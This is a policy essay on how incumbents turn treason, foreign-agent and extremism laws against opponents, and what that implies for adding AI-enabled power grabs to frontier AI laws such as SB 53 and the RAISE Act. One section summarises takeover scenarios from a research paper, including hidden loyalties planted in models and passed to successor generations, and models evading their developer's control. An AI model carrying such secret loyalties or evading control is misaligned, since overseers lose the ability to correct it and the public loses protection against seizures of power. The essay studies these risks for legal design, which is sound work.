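# How governments turn laws against illegitimate power on their opponents, and what that means for a law on AI-enabled power grabs

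## Legal categories of illegitimate power, and the gap in AI law

Most states have laws against gaining or using political power in certain ways. Treason laws are the old example, and laws on foreign agents, extremism and subversion are mostly newer. Each of these laws contains a legal category of illegitimate power, which is a definition that marks some way of gaining, using or influencing power as illegitimate. Each also imposes a duty, a ban or a punishment on whoever falls under that definition.

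Legislators usually justify these laws as protection for a political order. But incumbents, meaning those who hold government power now, control enforcement. If they try to grab more power, the people enforcing the law are the ones it should restrain. Governments have used such laws against opposition parties, journalists and civil society groups.

Some researchers now want the law to also cover AI-enabled power grabs, in which someone uses means that advanced AI makes possible to seize control over a state or society outside lawful process, or to entrench themselves in power, becoming hard to remove by lawful means. This would be a new harm category in AI law, a class of outcome that triggers duties or penalties. Without it, AI developers have no duty under AI law to look for the danger, but adding it gives governments one more accusation to use against their opponents.

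### Labels, bans and crimes

Laws against illegitimate power come in roughly three forms, and they differ in how much an official has to prove before somebody gets hurt.

The mildest legal category, on paper, is a label that carries duties. An official, or a test in the statute, classes a person or organisation as, for example, a foreign agent. Those labelled may keep working, but they have to register, mark their publications, file extra accounts and pay fines if they fail to comply. Nobody has to show that they did any harm. Such a label lets officials make an activity expensive and disreputable without banning it.

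A ban by designation goes further. Designation is an official act that puts a person or organisation on a list with legal consequences. Under a ban, the listed organisation can no longer lawfully operate, and joining it, funding it or showing its symbol can become an offence. A prosecutor may then need to prove only that the defendant is linked to the listed organisation, not that the organisation was ever dangerous.

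A prosecutor who charges a crime, such as subversion or the seizure of power, has to prove each element of the offence against a named person. This is the heaviest burden of the three forms, but much of the damage can come before the verdict. Police can search and arrest on suspicion, a judge can order detention before trial, and a candidate acquitted two years later has still missed the election. A legislature can also combine the forms, for example by making repeated breach of a labelling duty a crime.

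### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes in detail how such a power grab might happen. It starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers hold some power because they can refuse to cooperate. They would lose that power if AI systems did their jobs.

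Forethought identifies three risk factors. First, AI systems that replace staff could be openly loyal to one leader, for instance because a head of state insists that military systems obey the commander-in-chief. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, a chief executive could replace human researchers with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought models that had it. Third, a handful of people could have sole access to the strongest AI capabilities in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a power grab, and it sees a risk in established democracies too.

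Some of the routes the paper describes are military: a command structure that gives one person too much control over autonomous weapons, secret loyalties built into those weapons, hacking them, or quickly and secretly building a private force of them. Others are more familiar. The paper counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes growing concern since then about backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks on their power. In its scenario of an executive coup, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency on national security grounds and keeps the best systems for himself. He wins landslides with finely targeted messages, monitors the population and brings selective lawsuits against opponents. Then he stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the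 legislature.

Most of those steps look lawful while they are happening, and one of them is using the law against opponents. Governments hold many legal powers that they never fully use because they lack the staff. As Forethought points out, cheap AI labour would remove that limit and let a leader enforce rules selectively against opponents. So selective enforcement is part of the threat as well as a possible side effect of a law meant to prevent power grabs, and any new legal category would give a leader more rules to enforce this way.

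The AI part of this account rests on scenarios and reasoning, because no coup of this kind has happened. The paper, published in April 2025, assumes AI systems far more capable than those that existed then. It argues for acting early because rules take time to establish and the relevant capabilities could arrive quickly. It recommends that governments use procurement, regulation and legislation to require safeguards from AI developers: audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and openness about what models can do. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. The hope is that some, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, will be hard for one person to undo, and that leaders who cannot know who will be able to seize power have reason to agree on limits now.

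### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Two American states, California and New York, have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, that the two laws are starting to work as a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risk.

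Both laws attach their main duties to "catastrophic risk", and they define it in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the bill for damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

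- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A bloodless seizure of power does not meet the first part of that definition. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project builds a hidden loyalty into the army's robots, has them surround the White House, and declares himself head of state. The robots have arguably evaded the control of their user, the army, so the conduct requirement may be met. But no one has been killed and no property has been damaged. The New York law expressly excludes lost share value from property damage, so losses from a stock market crash on the day of the coup would not count.

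The law might also fail to cover a violent coup. If a chief executive ordered a swarm of drones to kill a government's leaders, more than 50 people might die, but a human would have directed the operation, the weapons would be conventional and the drones would have followed their owner's orders. The legislators were worried about models that act without supervision or escape control, whereas the danger in a power grab may come from a model that obeys.

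Both definitions also exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion does not cover a president's illegal orders, but many of the important steps in the executive coup described above happen under colour of law, and the government's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. New York also defines the "person" who can be a frontier developer as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body, so a public agency that trains its own model does not have a developer's duties.

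Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but a framework that never mentions coups can comply. In California, an employee who reports a danger to the public is protected from retaliation if the danger results from a catastrophic risk or if the developer has broken the act. An engineer who finds a secret loyalty, but cannot connect it to mass casualties, a billion dollars or a breach of the act, is in a weaker position. Some duties help incidentally. For example, both laws make large developers describe how they secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) against unauthorised modification, including by insiders. This is more relevant to a rogue employee than to a chief executive who can authorise the modification.

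A coup would still be illegal under ordinary criminal law. California's definition fits the dangers named in its findings well enough (AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control), so leaving out the seizure of power is not obviously a drafting mistake. Other lawmakers have defined catastrophe in much the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California, New York and Illinois measures with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from 2026. The federal draft drops the single-incident requirement but still defines catastrophe by death, serious injury and property damage. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could prevent a state from adding the seizure of power to its own list of harms.

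The same omission appears in how specialists classify AI harms. Curl and Rozenshtein divide them into six groups: disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. They call the list illustrative, and they discuss concentration of power mainly as a consideration in designing rules rather than as a harm that rules might target. Some bills and rules elsewhere mention power or subversion.

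### The argument from abuse

There is a case against simply adding "or an illegitimate seizure of power" to the definition.

1. People disagree about which ways of gaining and using power are legitimate.
2. Anyone can count deaths and dollars after the event, but somebody has to judge whether a use of power was illegitimate.
3. The incumbent controls the first judgement, through ministries, regulators, police and prosecutors.
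4. The people whom incumbents accuse are often their rivals.
5. Therefore a legal category of illegitimate power can entrench the incumbent.

The disagreement in premise 1 is easy to observe, and it is sharpest when the category would matter most. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, then asks what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. It also acknowledges that there is no sharp line between some misuse and legal activity such as lobbying. Attempts to define the category tend to widen the problem. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts not only coups as political disempowerment, but also democratic backsliding and the corporate capture of governance bodies. These are real phenomena, but political opponents also accuse each other of them in ordinary election years.

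Premise 2 is conceptual and slightly oversimplified. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require judgement about whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether a model "materially" contributed. But two officials from rival parties can agree that 12 people died, whatever they think of the company. They may have no comparable fact to agree on when the charge is that a campaign, a merger or an emergency decree was a power grab.

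The argument depends mostly on the remaining two premises, which are empirical. Premise 3 is much weaker where there is an independent prosecutor, or where a court must rule before a designation takes effect, because the incumbent then has less control over the first judgement. How often the accused are rivals can be checked against the record, and it varies between countries and between laws. The conclusion is only that the category *can* entrench the incumbent. Showing that it usually does would require evidence about how officials have applied such laws and whether courts corrected them in time to matter.

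Premise 4 has an AI version. In online discussion of the Forethought paper, one reader sketched a cynical future in which leaders install their allies to supervise or run the AI labs, and move against people they dislike, in the name of preventing AI-enabled coups. The reader offered this as a possibility to consider, without endorsing it. Another agreed that fear of a power grab by the other side can make people want more power for themselves. This is speculation, but leaders could act this way in good faith. A leader who honestly believes that a rival plans to seize power through an AI company has every reason to put someone trustworthy in charge of it, and may well take that to mean an ally.

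Taken by itself, the argument would also rule out laws against treason and election fraud, which few people would repeal. It also leaves out the harm of having no category, which everyone would suffer if the grab succeeded. But it does establish that wording and procedure matter more here than they do for a casualty threshold, because the likely abuser may also be the enforcer.

### Courts and the tests they apply

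The main check on the incumbent's first judgement is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a law or official act is lawful. Its value depends on how independent the judges are and how quickly they rule, since a late ruling does not reopen a newspaper that has already closed.

Courts often ask whether a restriction is foreseeable, meaning that people can tell from the law, with legal advice if they need it, what conduct it punishes. A ban on entering a parliament with weapons meets this test much more clearly than a ban on "undermining the state". Courts may also ask whether the restriction is proportionate, which means that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. Dissolving an association because it filed its accounts late would be hard to defend as proportionate. Foreseeability helps with premise 2 because it narrows what the official has to judge.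 It does little about premise 4, because a government can enforce even a clear law only against its rivals.

In Europe both tests have a basis in the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty among members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Under the convention a state may restrict speech or association only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. People who have exhausted the legal remedies within that state can take their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court's judgments bind the state, but it cannot annul a national law, and cases often take years.

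The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives opinions on draft laws as well as enacted ones, so it can object to a legal category before any official has used it. But its opinions are not binding, and a government can pass the law anyway.

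## Foreign agent laws

A foreign agent law makes people who work for foreign interests register with the state and disclose what they do. It usually imposes only a label and duties like these, so it looks mild on paper. Incumbents also have a respectable argument for it, because foreign governments do try to influence other countries' politics, often secretly, and voters can judge a campaign better when they know who pays for it. In its *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024), the Venice Commission recommended repealing a Georgian law of this type but accepted that foreign funding of associations can raise legitimate concerns.

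Who counts as a foreign agent should depend on whether a foreign state or donor controls their work, but control is difficult to prove. Foreign funding is much easier to prove, but many charities, newspapers and universities accept grants from abroad without taking orders from the donor. A law that treats foreign funding as proof of control will therefore cover many people who are not agents, and officials can choose which of them to pursue.

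### How Russia widened its definition

In July 2012, a few months after large protests over a disputed parliamentary election, Russia's parliament created the status of "foreign agent" for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Federal Law N. 121-FZ on Non-Commercial Organisations* (2014), the status applied to NGOs that were registered in Russia, received money or property from a foreign source, and took part in political activity.

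The law set no minimum for foreign funding. One rouble from a foreign citizen counted, as did an international prize or a laptop from a foreign company. "Political activity" meant taking part in actions intended to change state policy, or shaping public opinion to that end. The Venice Commission pointed out that two groups could receive the same grant and do the same work, and only the one that disagreed with the government would be a foreign agent.

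The law listed activities that did not count as political, including science, culture, health care and the protection of plants and animals, but the list gave groups little protection. According to the Venice Commission, prosecutors still told more than ten environmental groups to register. Officials considered it political to send information to the UN Committee Against Torture, bring cases to the Strasbourg court, or hold seminars on government policy. They also disagreed among themselves. When Shield and Sword, a human rights group, applied to register, the Justice Ministry refused because the group's aims were in line with the constitution, and the Prosecutor's Office called the refusal an abuse of authority.

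Almost no organisation volunteered for the label. In June 2014 parliament therefore allowed the ministry to register organisations without their consent, which turned a self-declaration into a designation. Over the next eight years it loosened the other conditions:

- **2017:** Parliament extended the status to foreign media outlets, shortly after the US Justice Department had made the American arm of the Russian broadcaster RT register as a foreign agent.
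- **2019:** Individuals became eligible if they received foreign money and helped to make or spread the material of listed outlets.
- **2020:** Parliament added politically active individuals and unregistered groups with foreign backing.
- **2022:** A single new law covered all "persons under foreign influence". Influence could mean foreign support of any kind, or pressure, persuasion or "other means". Foreign money was no longer necessary.

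In July 2021 the Venice Commission called Russia's 2020 changes serious violations of basic rights. It recommended abandoning the special regime, or at least narrowing the definition of a foreign agent substantially. A year later parliament widened the definition again, to include foreign influence through "persuasion". That word is the most important part of the definition because anyone who holds an opinion that is also common abroad may have been persuaded of it, and a court can't check this the way it can check whether a bank transfer took place.

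### From paperwork to exclusion

In the original version, the consequences were mostly administrative. A listed NGO had to keep separate accounts for foreign money, report on its activities every six months and on its spending every quarter, pay for an annual audit, and mark its publications as the work of a foreign agent. Serious evasion could bring up to two years in prison.

Later laws added disabilities that have little to do with disclosure. A person on the register may not:

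- hold public office, join the civil service or stand for election;
- teach children or produce material for them;
- organise public events or receive state funding;
- freely spend certain Russian income, such as royalties and rent, which since March 2025 has gone into a special account that stays locked until the ministry removes the person from the register.

Most of these restrictions are hard to explain as transparency measures. For example, the public does not learn who funds a poet when the law bars her from teaching children.

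The ministry had made more than 1,000 entries in the register by the end of 2025. On 6 November 2026 it added two opposition parties, neither of which is officially registered as a party, according to Meduza's *Russia adds two unregistered antiwar opposition parties to its ‘foreign agents’ list* (2026). The politician Ilya Yashin founded one, Mirnaya Rossiya ("Peaceful Russia"), in exile. Yekaterina Duntsova, a journalist who had tried to run for president, founded the other, Rassvet ("Dawn"), in the Russian city of Tver. The same batch included a poet, a feminist activist and a human rights activist. The ministry alleged that those listed had spread false information about government policy and spoken out against the invasion of Ukraine.

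Two weeks later the Russian Ministry of Justice listed eight more people and projects, and gave its reasons for each in a notice, *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026). It accused all eight of spreading false information about the authorities' decisions and policies, and of helping to create or spread the material of existing foreign agents. It said six had opposed the war and three had spread false information about the electoral system. No entry mentions money received from abroad.

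Most of the eight had some foreign connection, such as living abroad or dealing with organisations that Russia has banned as "undesirable". But the ministry named no such connection for one of them, an information channel called Krasny Temnik. The stated grounds were false information, calls to join unauthorised rallies, and passing on foreign agents' material. Since many foreign agents are Russian citizens, a Russian can now be given the status for quoting another Russian who already has it.

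The Russian government may also target people who pay foreign agents. Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry seeks bank records on ‘foreign agents’* (2026) describes a draft order that would require banks to report the name, address, account number and phone numbers of anyone who sends money to a foreign agent's account. The ministry expected the order to take effect on 24 December 2026. Some small donors will presumably stop giving, even if no one looks at the data.

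### Ecodefence and Kobaliya

Seventy-three Russian organisations challenged the 2012 law at the European Court of Human Rights. The first applied in 2013, and the court ruled nine years later, in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (June 2022).

The court accepted that making NGO funding more transparent could in principle serve the legitimate aim of protecting public order. But it ruled against the law because its central terms, "political activity" and "foreign funding", were too vague for an organisation to foresee whether they applied to it. The government had also not given sufficient reasons for creating a separate category of organisations with its own label, audits, reports and heavy fines. The court also rejected the idea, which underlay much of Russia's argument, that outside scrutiny of a country's human rights record threatens its national interests. The Venice Commission quotes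 this passage and notes that the convention makes the rights of everyone in its territory a concern of all member states.

*Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* followed in October 2024. The court joined 107 applications, the oldest from 2016, from media outlets and individuals as well as NGOs, and found violations of the rights to expression, association and private life. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Tierce intervention du Commissaire aux droits de l’homme du Conseil de l’Europe* (2026), a submission to a later Georgian case, gives the central reasoning of both cases. The court reasoned that the label misleads the public by implying foreign control that nobody has shown, and stigmatises those who bear it by implying disloyalty or subversive intent.

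Neither judgment helped the applicants much. By June 2022 the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had stopped carrying out new Strasbourg judgments. Several of the organisations in *Ecodefence* had closed before they won. The 2022 law, the broadest version so far, came into force less than six months after the *Ecodefence* judgment.

### Hungary changes the design

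Hungary's experience was different because European Union law applied there. A 2017 law required civil society organisations that received more than a set amount of money from abroad to register, publicly declare that they had done so, and publish the sources of the money. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the law in June 2020, after three years rather than nine. The court held that Hungary could pursue transparency but could not presume that all foreign support endangers the state's political and economic interests. Hungary repealed the law in 2021.

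In December 2023 Hungary's parliament passed a new sovereignty law, which set up a Sovereignty Protection Office instead of a register or a general labelling duty. The office could investigate organisations and people it suspected of serving foreign interests, demand information from them and publish its conclusions. It could not fine anybody, but a report calling a newspaper an instrument of foreign influence in effect labelled it, and the newspaper had no ordinary appeal against the report. A separate provision made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to use prohibited foreign funding in an election campaign. The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice over the law in October 2024.

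### What the Venice Commission objects to

Vagueness, the first fault found in Russia's law, is the easiest for a legislature to fix, at least in theory. The Georgian law that the Venice Commission reviewed in 2024 looks more precise, since it requires an organisation to register if more than 20% of its yearly income comes from a "foreign power". But a foreign power could be any person without Georgian citizenship, and the money could come through an intermediary, so an organisation might have to investigate its donors' donors to find out whether it must register. Georgian officials could not explain to the Venice Commission why 20% of an organisation's income amounts to foreign influence.

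The stigma of the term "foreign agent" has proved harder to remove through drafting. In a 2012 poll by the Levada Centre, 62% of Russian respondents viewed the term negatively. The Venice Commission also cites reports that homeless people refused shelter from a charity that winter because they did not want help from foreign agents. Russia's Constitutional Court said in April 2014 that the Soviet-era stereotypes had lost their meaning. The Commission was unconvinced and recommended a more neutral term.

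Other governments tried different terms. Hungary chose "organisations receiving support from abroad", and Georgia's ruling party replaced "agents of foreign influence" with "organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The Venice Commission found much the same harm in each, because officials had spent months attacking foreign-funded groups before the law labelled them, and the softer terms took on the meaning of those attacks.

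Governments have answered least well the objection that foreign agent laws are unnecessary. Georgian NGOs already had to register, report their employees and file monthly salary declarations. Foreign-funded projects that claimed tax benefits appeared in a public register, broadcasters had to disclose their sources of financing, and lobbyists had to report every month. The Venice Commission asked what information was still missing under these rules but received no convincing explanation, and nobody had carried out a risk assessment.

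Georgian officials also gave a broader justification, telling the Venice Commission that some associations were spreading disinformation under foreign influence and harming democracy. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights reports that the prime minister has repeatedly accused foreign-funded groups of taking part in five attempted revolutions. Russian officials made a related argument in 2013, citing the UN Charter principle that states should not interfere in each other's domestic affairs. These are serious accusations, and a government that can prove one can use ordinary criminal law. A register of everyone with foreign grants is a poor way to find the few who are plotting something, because they are unlikely to register.

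The Venice Commission does not rule out a transparency law. It accepts that requiring reports to the authorities can be legitimate, but it would limit compulsory publication of donors to political parties and paid lobbyists. If existing rules prove insufficient, it prefers amending them to creating a separate regime for foreign money.

The Venice Commission's remaining objections concern enforcement. In 2014 it criticised the sanctions in Russia's law as severe and recommended that no order to dissolve an organisation take effect until a court had reviewed it. A few weeks earlier, Russia's Constitutional Court had struck down the rigid minimum fines but left the rest of the law in place. In 2025 the Commission added that Georgia's enforcement body lacked independence and that the criminal penalties in a new Georgian law were disproportionate, according to the Council of Europe's summary,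 *Venice Commission publishes Opinion on the Law of Georgia*.

### An American law in Georgian

The new law was the Parliament of Georgia's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025). The ruling party, Georgian Dream, presented it as a direct translation of the American act of the same name, according to OC Media's *Council of Europe’s Venice Commission recommends repeal of several restrictive Georgian laws*. Congress passed the American act, known as FARA, in 1938, when it was worried about Nazi propaganda.

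The Georgian law closely resembles the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. It regulates material that agents send through "interstate or foreign commerce", although Georgia is not a federation, and requires them to disclose spending on primaries and caucuses. The fines use the same figures, in lari instead of dollars.

| | United States | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| What makes someone an agent | Acting at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal, and doing political, publicity, fundraising or lobbying work for it | Nearly the same words |
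| Who enforces the law | Justice Department | Anti-Corruption Bureau until March 2026, then the State Audit Office |
| Maximum for a wilful breach | Five years in prison; $10,000 fine in the act itself | Five years in prison or a fine of 10,000 lari |
| Maximum for lesser breaches, such as missing labels | Six months; $5,000 | Six months; 5,000 lari |

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, foreign money alone does not make someone an agent. The person must act on behalf of a foreign principal and under its direction or at its "request", a word that a federal appeals court read narrowly in 1982 to mean something stronger than a plea. The act also covers companies and individuals. According to the Venice Commission, non-profit organisations make up only around 5% of registrants, and these are mainly branches of foreign political parties.

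Read literally, the Georgian definition also requires an order, request, direction or control from abroad, but officials have not read it that way. In August 2025 the Anti-Corruption Bureau wrote to organisations that had not registered and warned them of criminal liability. According to the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, the bureau reasoned that bank and tax records showed the groups' money came mainly from abroad, and that public information showed their work was "political". Those are the two tests of Russia's 2012 law. The bureau did not allege that anyone abroad was giving the groups instructions.

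The same wording also covers different groups in each country. Both the United States and Georgia exempt domestic news outlets, but only if no foreign principal finances them. Most American newspapers meet this condition, but many independent Georgian outlets depend on foreign grants and so lose the exemption.

Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, replied that the Venice Commission had condemned Georgia for something it would not dare to criticise in America (Imedi, *Georgian Parliament Speaker on Venice Commission*, 2025). The complaint has some force, because FARA's definitions are also broad. Much of the law's mildness comes from prosecutors' restraint. An audit by the Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. A later administration could reverse that policy of restraint.

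The Venice Commission answered that a statute works together with case law, legal principles and institutions, so an "exact analogue" of the text proves little. It warned of "arbitrariness, selective justice, and political misuse", according to Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia’s Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision*. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a new offence safe by borrowing tested wording from another country, because the legislature cannot also borrow the judges and prosecutors who narrowed that wording. The Georgian comparison alone cannot settle how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from courts.

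### Few registrations, much damage

Georgia has kept both its laws in force, but neither has achieved much by the usual measures. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) reports that 385 organisations had registered under the 2024 law by January 2026, out of 3,987 active non-commercial organisations. Some of the others have no foreign funding and need not register, but many refused on principle. The authorities had fined none of them by 20 February 2026, although the law sets a fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,300). In its explanatory note for the 2025 law, the government gave this mass refusal as the reason for harsher penalties. The register under the 2025 law contained 12 agents by December 2025.

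One disability rights group considered registering under the 2024 law but changed its mind when it saw that the Justice Ministry wanted personal and medical data about the people it helped. The group had no legal right to hand over that data.

The authorities have put pressure on organisations by other means. In June 2025 courts ordered eight prominent organisations to give the Anti-Corruption Bureau extensive legal, financial and personal information. From September the bureau sent demands to about 100 organisations under a separate law on grants, and dozens challenged them in court without success. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights heard in April 2026 that officials had inspected up to 137 organisations. When he wrote in August, they had not completed any of these inquiries. An unfinished inquiry helps an incumbent because it occupies the organisation's lawyers and produces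 no decision to appeal.

The most damaging measure was a freeze on bank accounts, which was not imposed under the foreign agent laws. In 2025 prosecutors investigating alleged sabotage during street protests had the accounts of 12 organisations frozen. A representative of one group told Human Rights Watch that the judge had cited its purchase of 30 gas masks, protective goggles and several flags. The group said the equipment was for staff who were monitoring or peacefully attending protests. Another group had enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not use it. By July 2026, prosecutors had not charged any civil society organisation or representative in that investigation.

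Foreign donors also need government approval for each grant. According to official figures, the government received 222 applications between April 2025 and June 2026, approved 177, rejected 10 and had 35 still under review. Those 35 accounted for about 40% of the money requested, and the figures leave out donors who never applied. The projects that failed to win approval include one funded by the British embassy to help four Georgian groups monitor the 2025 local elections.

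Human Rights Watch reports that of 114 community organisations active in 2024, 37 were still operating in 2025, and that 94% of the organisations surveyed by the Social Justice Center, a Georgian NGO, had cut their activities. The laws are not the only cause of this decline, because the United States ended most of its foreign aid in early 2025 and many Georgian groups had depended on that money. But the Georgian government also froze accounts and blocked grants, which made the lost funding much harder to replace.

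Two challenges to Georgia's laws are pending at the European Court of Human Rights. In one, 120 civil society organisations, 16 media outlets and four individuals contest the 2024 law, according to the Council of Europe's *Commissioner O’Flaherty intervenes in ECtHR case on Georgia’s ‘Foreign influence’ law*. In the other, which the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association filed in 2025, the association, two media organisations and the heads of all three contest the 2025 law. The court notified the association on 31 March 2026 that it had begun examining this case, according to InterPressNews' *The European Court of Human Rights has opened the substantive examination*.

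The applicants in the case on the 2025 law also allege an ulterior purpose, meaning that the official reason for a restriction hides another aim, such as silencing critics. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights suggests three kinds of evidence for this: the restrictive laws passed before and after this one, the hostile statements by senior politicians, and the investigations of dozens of groups. The authorities have not yet applied any of the law's requirements to these applicants, so the applicants argue in part that passing the law was enough to damage their reputation. If the court agrees, it could act before the prosecutions rather than years after them.

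### When governments pass these laws

Russia, Hungary and Georgia are prominent cases but may not be typical. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) covers 153 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2012. It uses event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event more likely at a given time, to study when countries first passed laws restricting foreign funding of domestic NGOs. Thirty-nine of the countries adopted such a law. Countries that received more foreign aid had a higher risk of adoption, and the risk grew further after competitive elections. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash argue that incumbents who have just won a competitive election see foreign-funded groups as support for the next challenger.

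In *The Assault on Civil Society*, Chaudhry (2022) studied why governments use legal restrictions instead of force, with data on all countries from 1990 to 2013 that separated administrative crackdowns on NGOs from violence against activists. She argues that governments tend to use violence against immediate threats, such as protests, and legal restrictions against slower ones, such as groups that could influence an election. Violence can draw more people onto the streets and damage a government's standing abroad, while a registration law is less risky and easier to defend.

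Both studies find associations, which don't establish why governments passed these laws. A government might restrict foreign money after a close election because it discovered interference during the campaign. But if covert influence were the main concern, these laws would probably follow evidence of it, and Georgia's parliament acted without a risk assessment. Russia passed its first law months after mass protests over an election. Georgia's ruling party revived its bill six months before a parliamentary election and passed the harsher version about five months after the election, while the opposition was boycotting parliament.

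## Extremism laws

Russia's extremism law goes further than its foreign agent register, because it lets courts ban an organisation. Supporters of such bans usually argue that a state should be able to close a violent movement before it kills somebody, and Russia did have violent movements. SOVA Center, a Moscow group that monitors nationalism and the misuse of these laws, notes in *Inappropriate enforcement of anti-extremist legislation in Russia in 2011* (2012) that far-right circles united against the legislation that year to defend associates convicted of incitement and violent hate crimes. But assault and murder are already crimes, so the case for an extremism law depends on what it adds to the existing criminal law.

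### What the 2002 law lists

The State Duma's *Federal Law No. 114 FZ on Counteraction of Extremist Activities* (2002) lists acts that count as "extremist activity" but gives no general definition of extremism. Any organisation, news outlet or person that plans or performs one of the listed acts is engaged in extremist activity.

| Act in the 2002 list | Does the wording require force or violence? |
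|---|---|
| Forcibly changing the constitutional system, or violating Russia's integrity | Yes for the first, unclear for the second |
| Subverting Russia's security | No |
| Seizing or acquiring official powers | No |
| Creating illegal military formations | No, though such groups are usually armed |
| Terrorist activity | Yes, in the ordinary meaning of the word |
| Stirring up racial, national or religious strife, or social hatred | Yes, though perhaps only for social hatred |
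| Abasing national dignity | No |
| Mass disturbances, hooliganism or vandalism out of hatred | Not always; vandalism can be damage to property |
| Propaganda that people are superior or deficient because of their religion, race, language or social group | No |

Displaying Nazi symbols, calling publicly for any listed act, and financing or otherwise encouraging one also count.

The item on seizing powers is the closest thing in the list to a ban on power grabs, and officials used it against people who wanted a referendum. In March 2006 Russia's media regulator cautioned a newspaper for publishing a text called "You voted, you have the right to judge". A small group called the Army of People's Will had written it, and wanted a referendum on letting voters reward or punish outgoing officials. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the regulator alleged that the text called for the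 "usurpation of public powers". A Moscow court banned the group as extremist in 2010. In 2017 several people were tried and convicted for continuing its work through a successor group.

Before passing the 2002 law, Russia had signed a treaty with a narrower definition of extremism. The 2001 Shanghai Convention, as quoted in Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko's *Freedom of Expression and Regulation of Extremism in Russia* (2018), defines extremism as an act aimed at "seizing or keeping power through the use ...", or a violent attack on the constitutional order or public security. The word "keeping" covers incumbents who use violence to stay in office. The 2002 law's item on taking power mentions only seizing or acquiring it, and doesn't require violence.

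Parliament later dropped that item but widened others. According to a Council of Europe parliamentary committee, amendments in 2006 removed the phrase "associated with violence or calls to violence" from the definition, so stirring up "social, racial, ethnic or religious discord" counted as extremism even without a link to violence. Parliament also added the public justification of terrorism and the mass distribution of extremist materials.

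Even where the law still referred to violence, this did not always protect people. Under Russian law, obstructing the authorities counts as extremism only if it involves violence or threats. In 2009 prosecutors in Novorossiysk warned two human rights activists over a protest against a law on the protection of minors, and over a poster with the slogan "Freedom is not granted, it has to be taken". A district court upheld the warning, citing the provision on obstruction, including its words about violence. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Karastelev and Others v. Russia* (2020), the district court reasoned that a call to "take" freedom put human rights above the state's interests.

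### From a warning to a prison sentence

The 2002 law sets out a sequence of measures, and the Criminal Code supplies the last one.

1. **Warning.** A prosecutor who finds "signs of extremism" in an organisation, or in just one of its branches, sends it a written warning. The Justice Ministry can also warn associations. The organisation may appeal to a court, and gets at least two months to correct the breach if correction is possible.
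2. **Application to liquidate.** If the organisation neither corrects the breach nor overturns the warning, or if new signs appear within twelve months, the law requires its liquidation. Officials can skip the warning if they allege extremist activity that caused harm or posed a real threat of it, including harm to the economic interests of the state.
3. **Suspension.** Once officials have applied to the court, they can suspend an association by their own decision. It may then not hold rallies, take part in elections or use its bank deposits, except for such things as wages, taxes and fines. It can appeal, but the suspension otherwise lasts until the court rules on liquidation.
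4. **Liquidation.** The court closes the organisation and all its branches, and any property left after creditors have been paid goes to the state.
5. **Prosecution.** Anyone who organises or takes part in the banned organisation's activity commits a crime under Article 282.2 of the Criminal Code.

Each measure makes the next easier to justify. Prosecutors can rely on the earlier warning when they seek liquidation, and on the liquidation when they bring the criminal case. Nobody has to prove at any stage that the organisation used violence or planned to.

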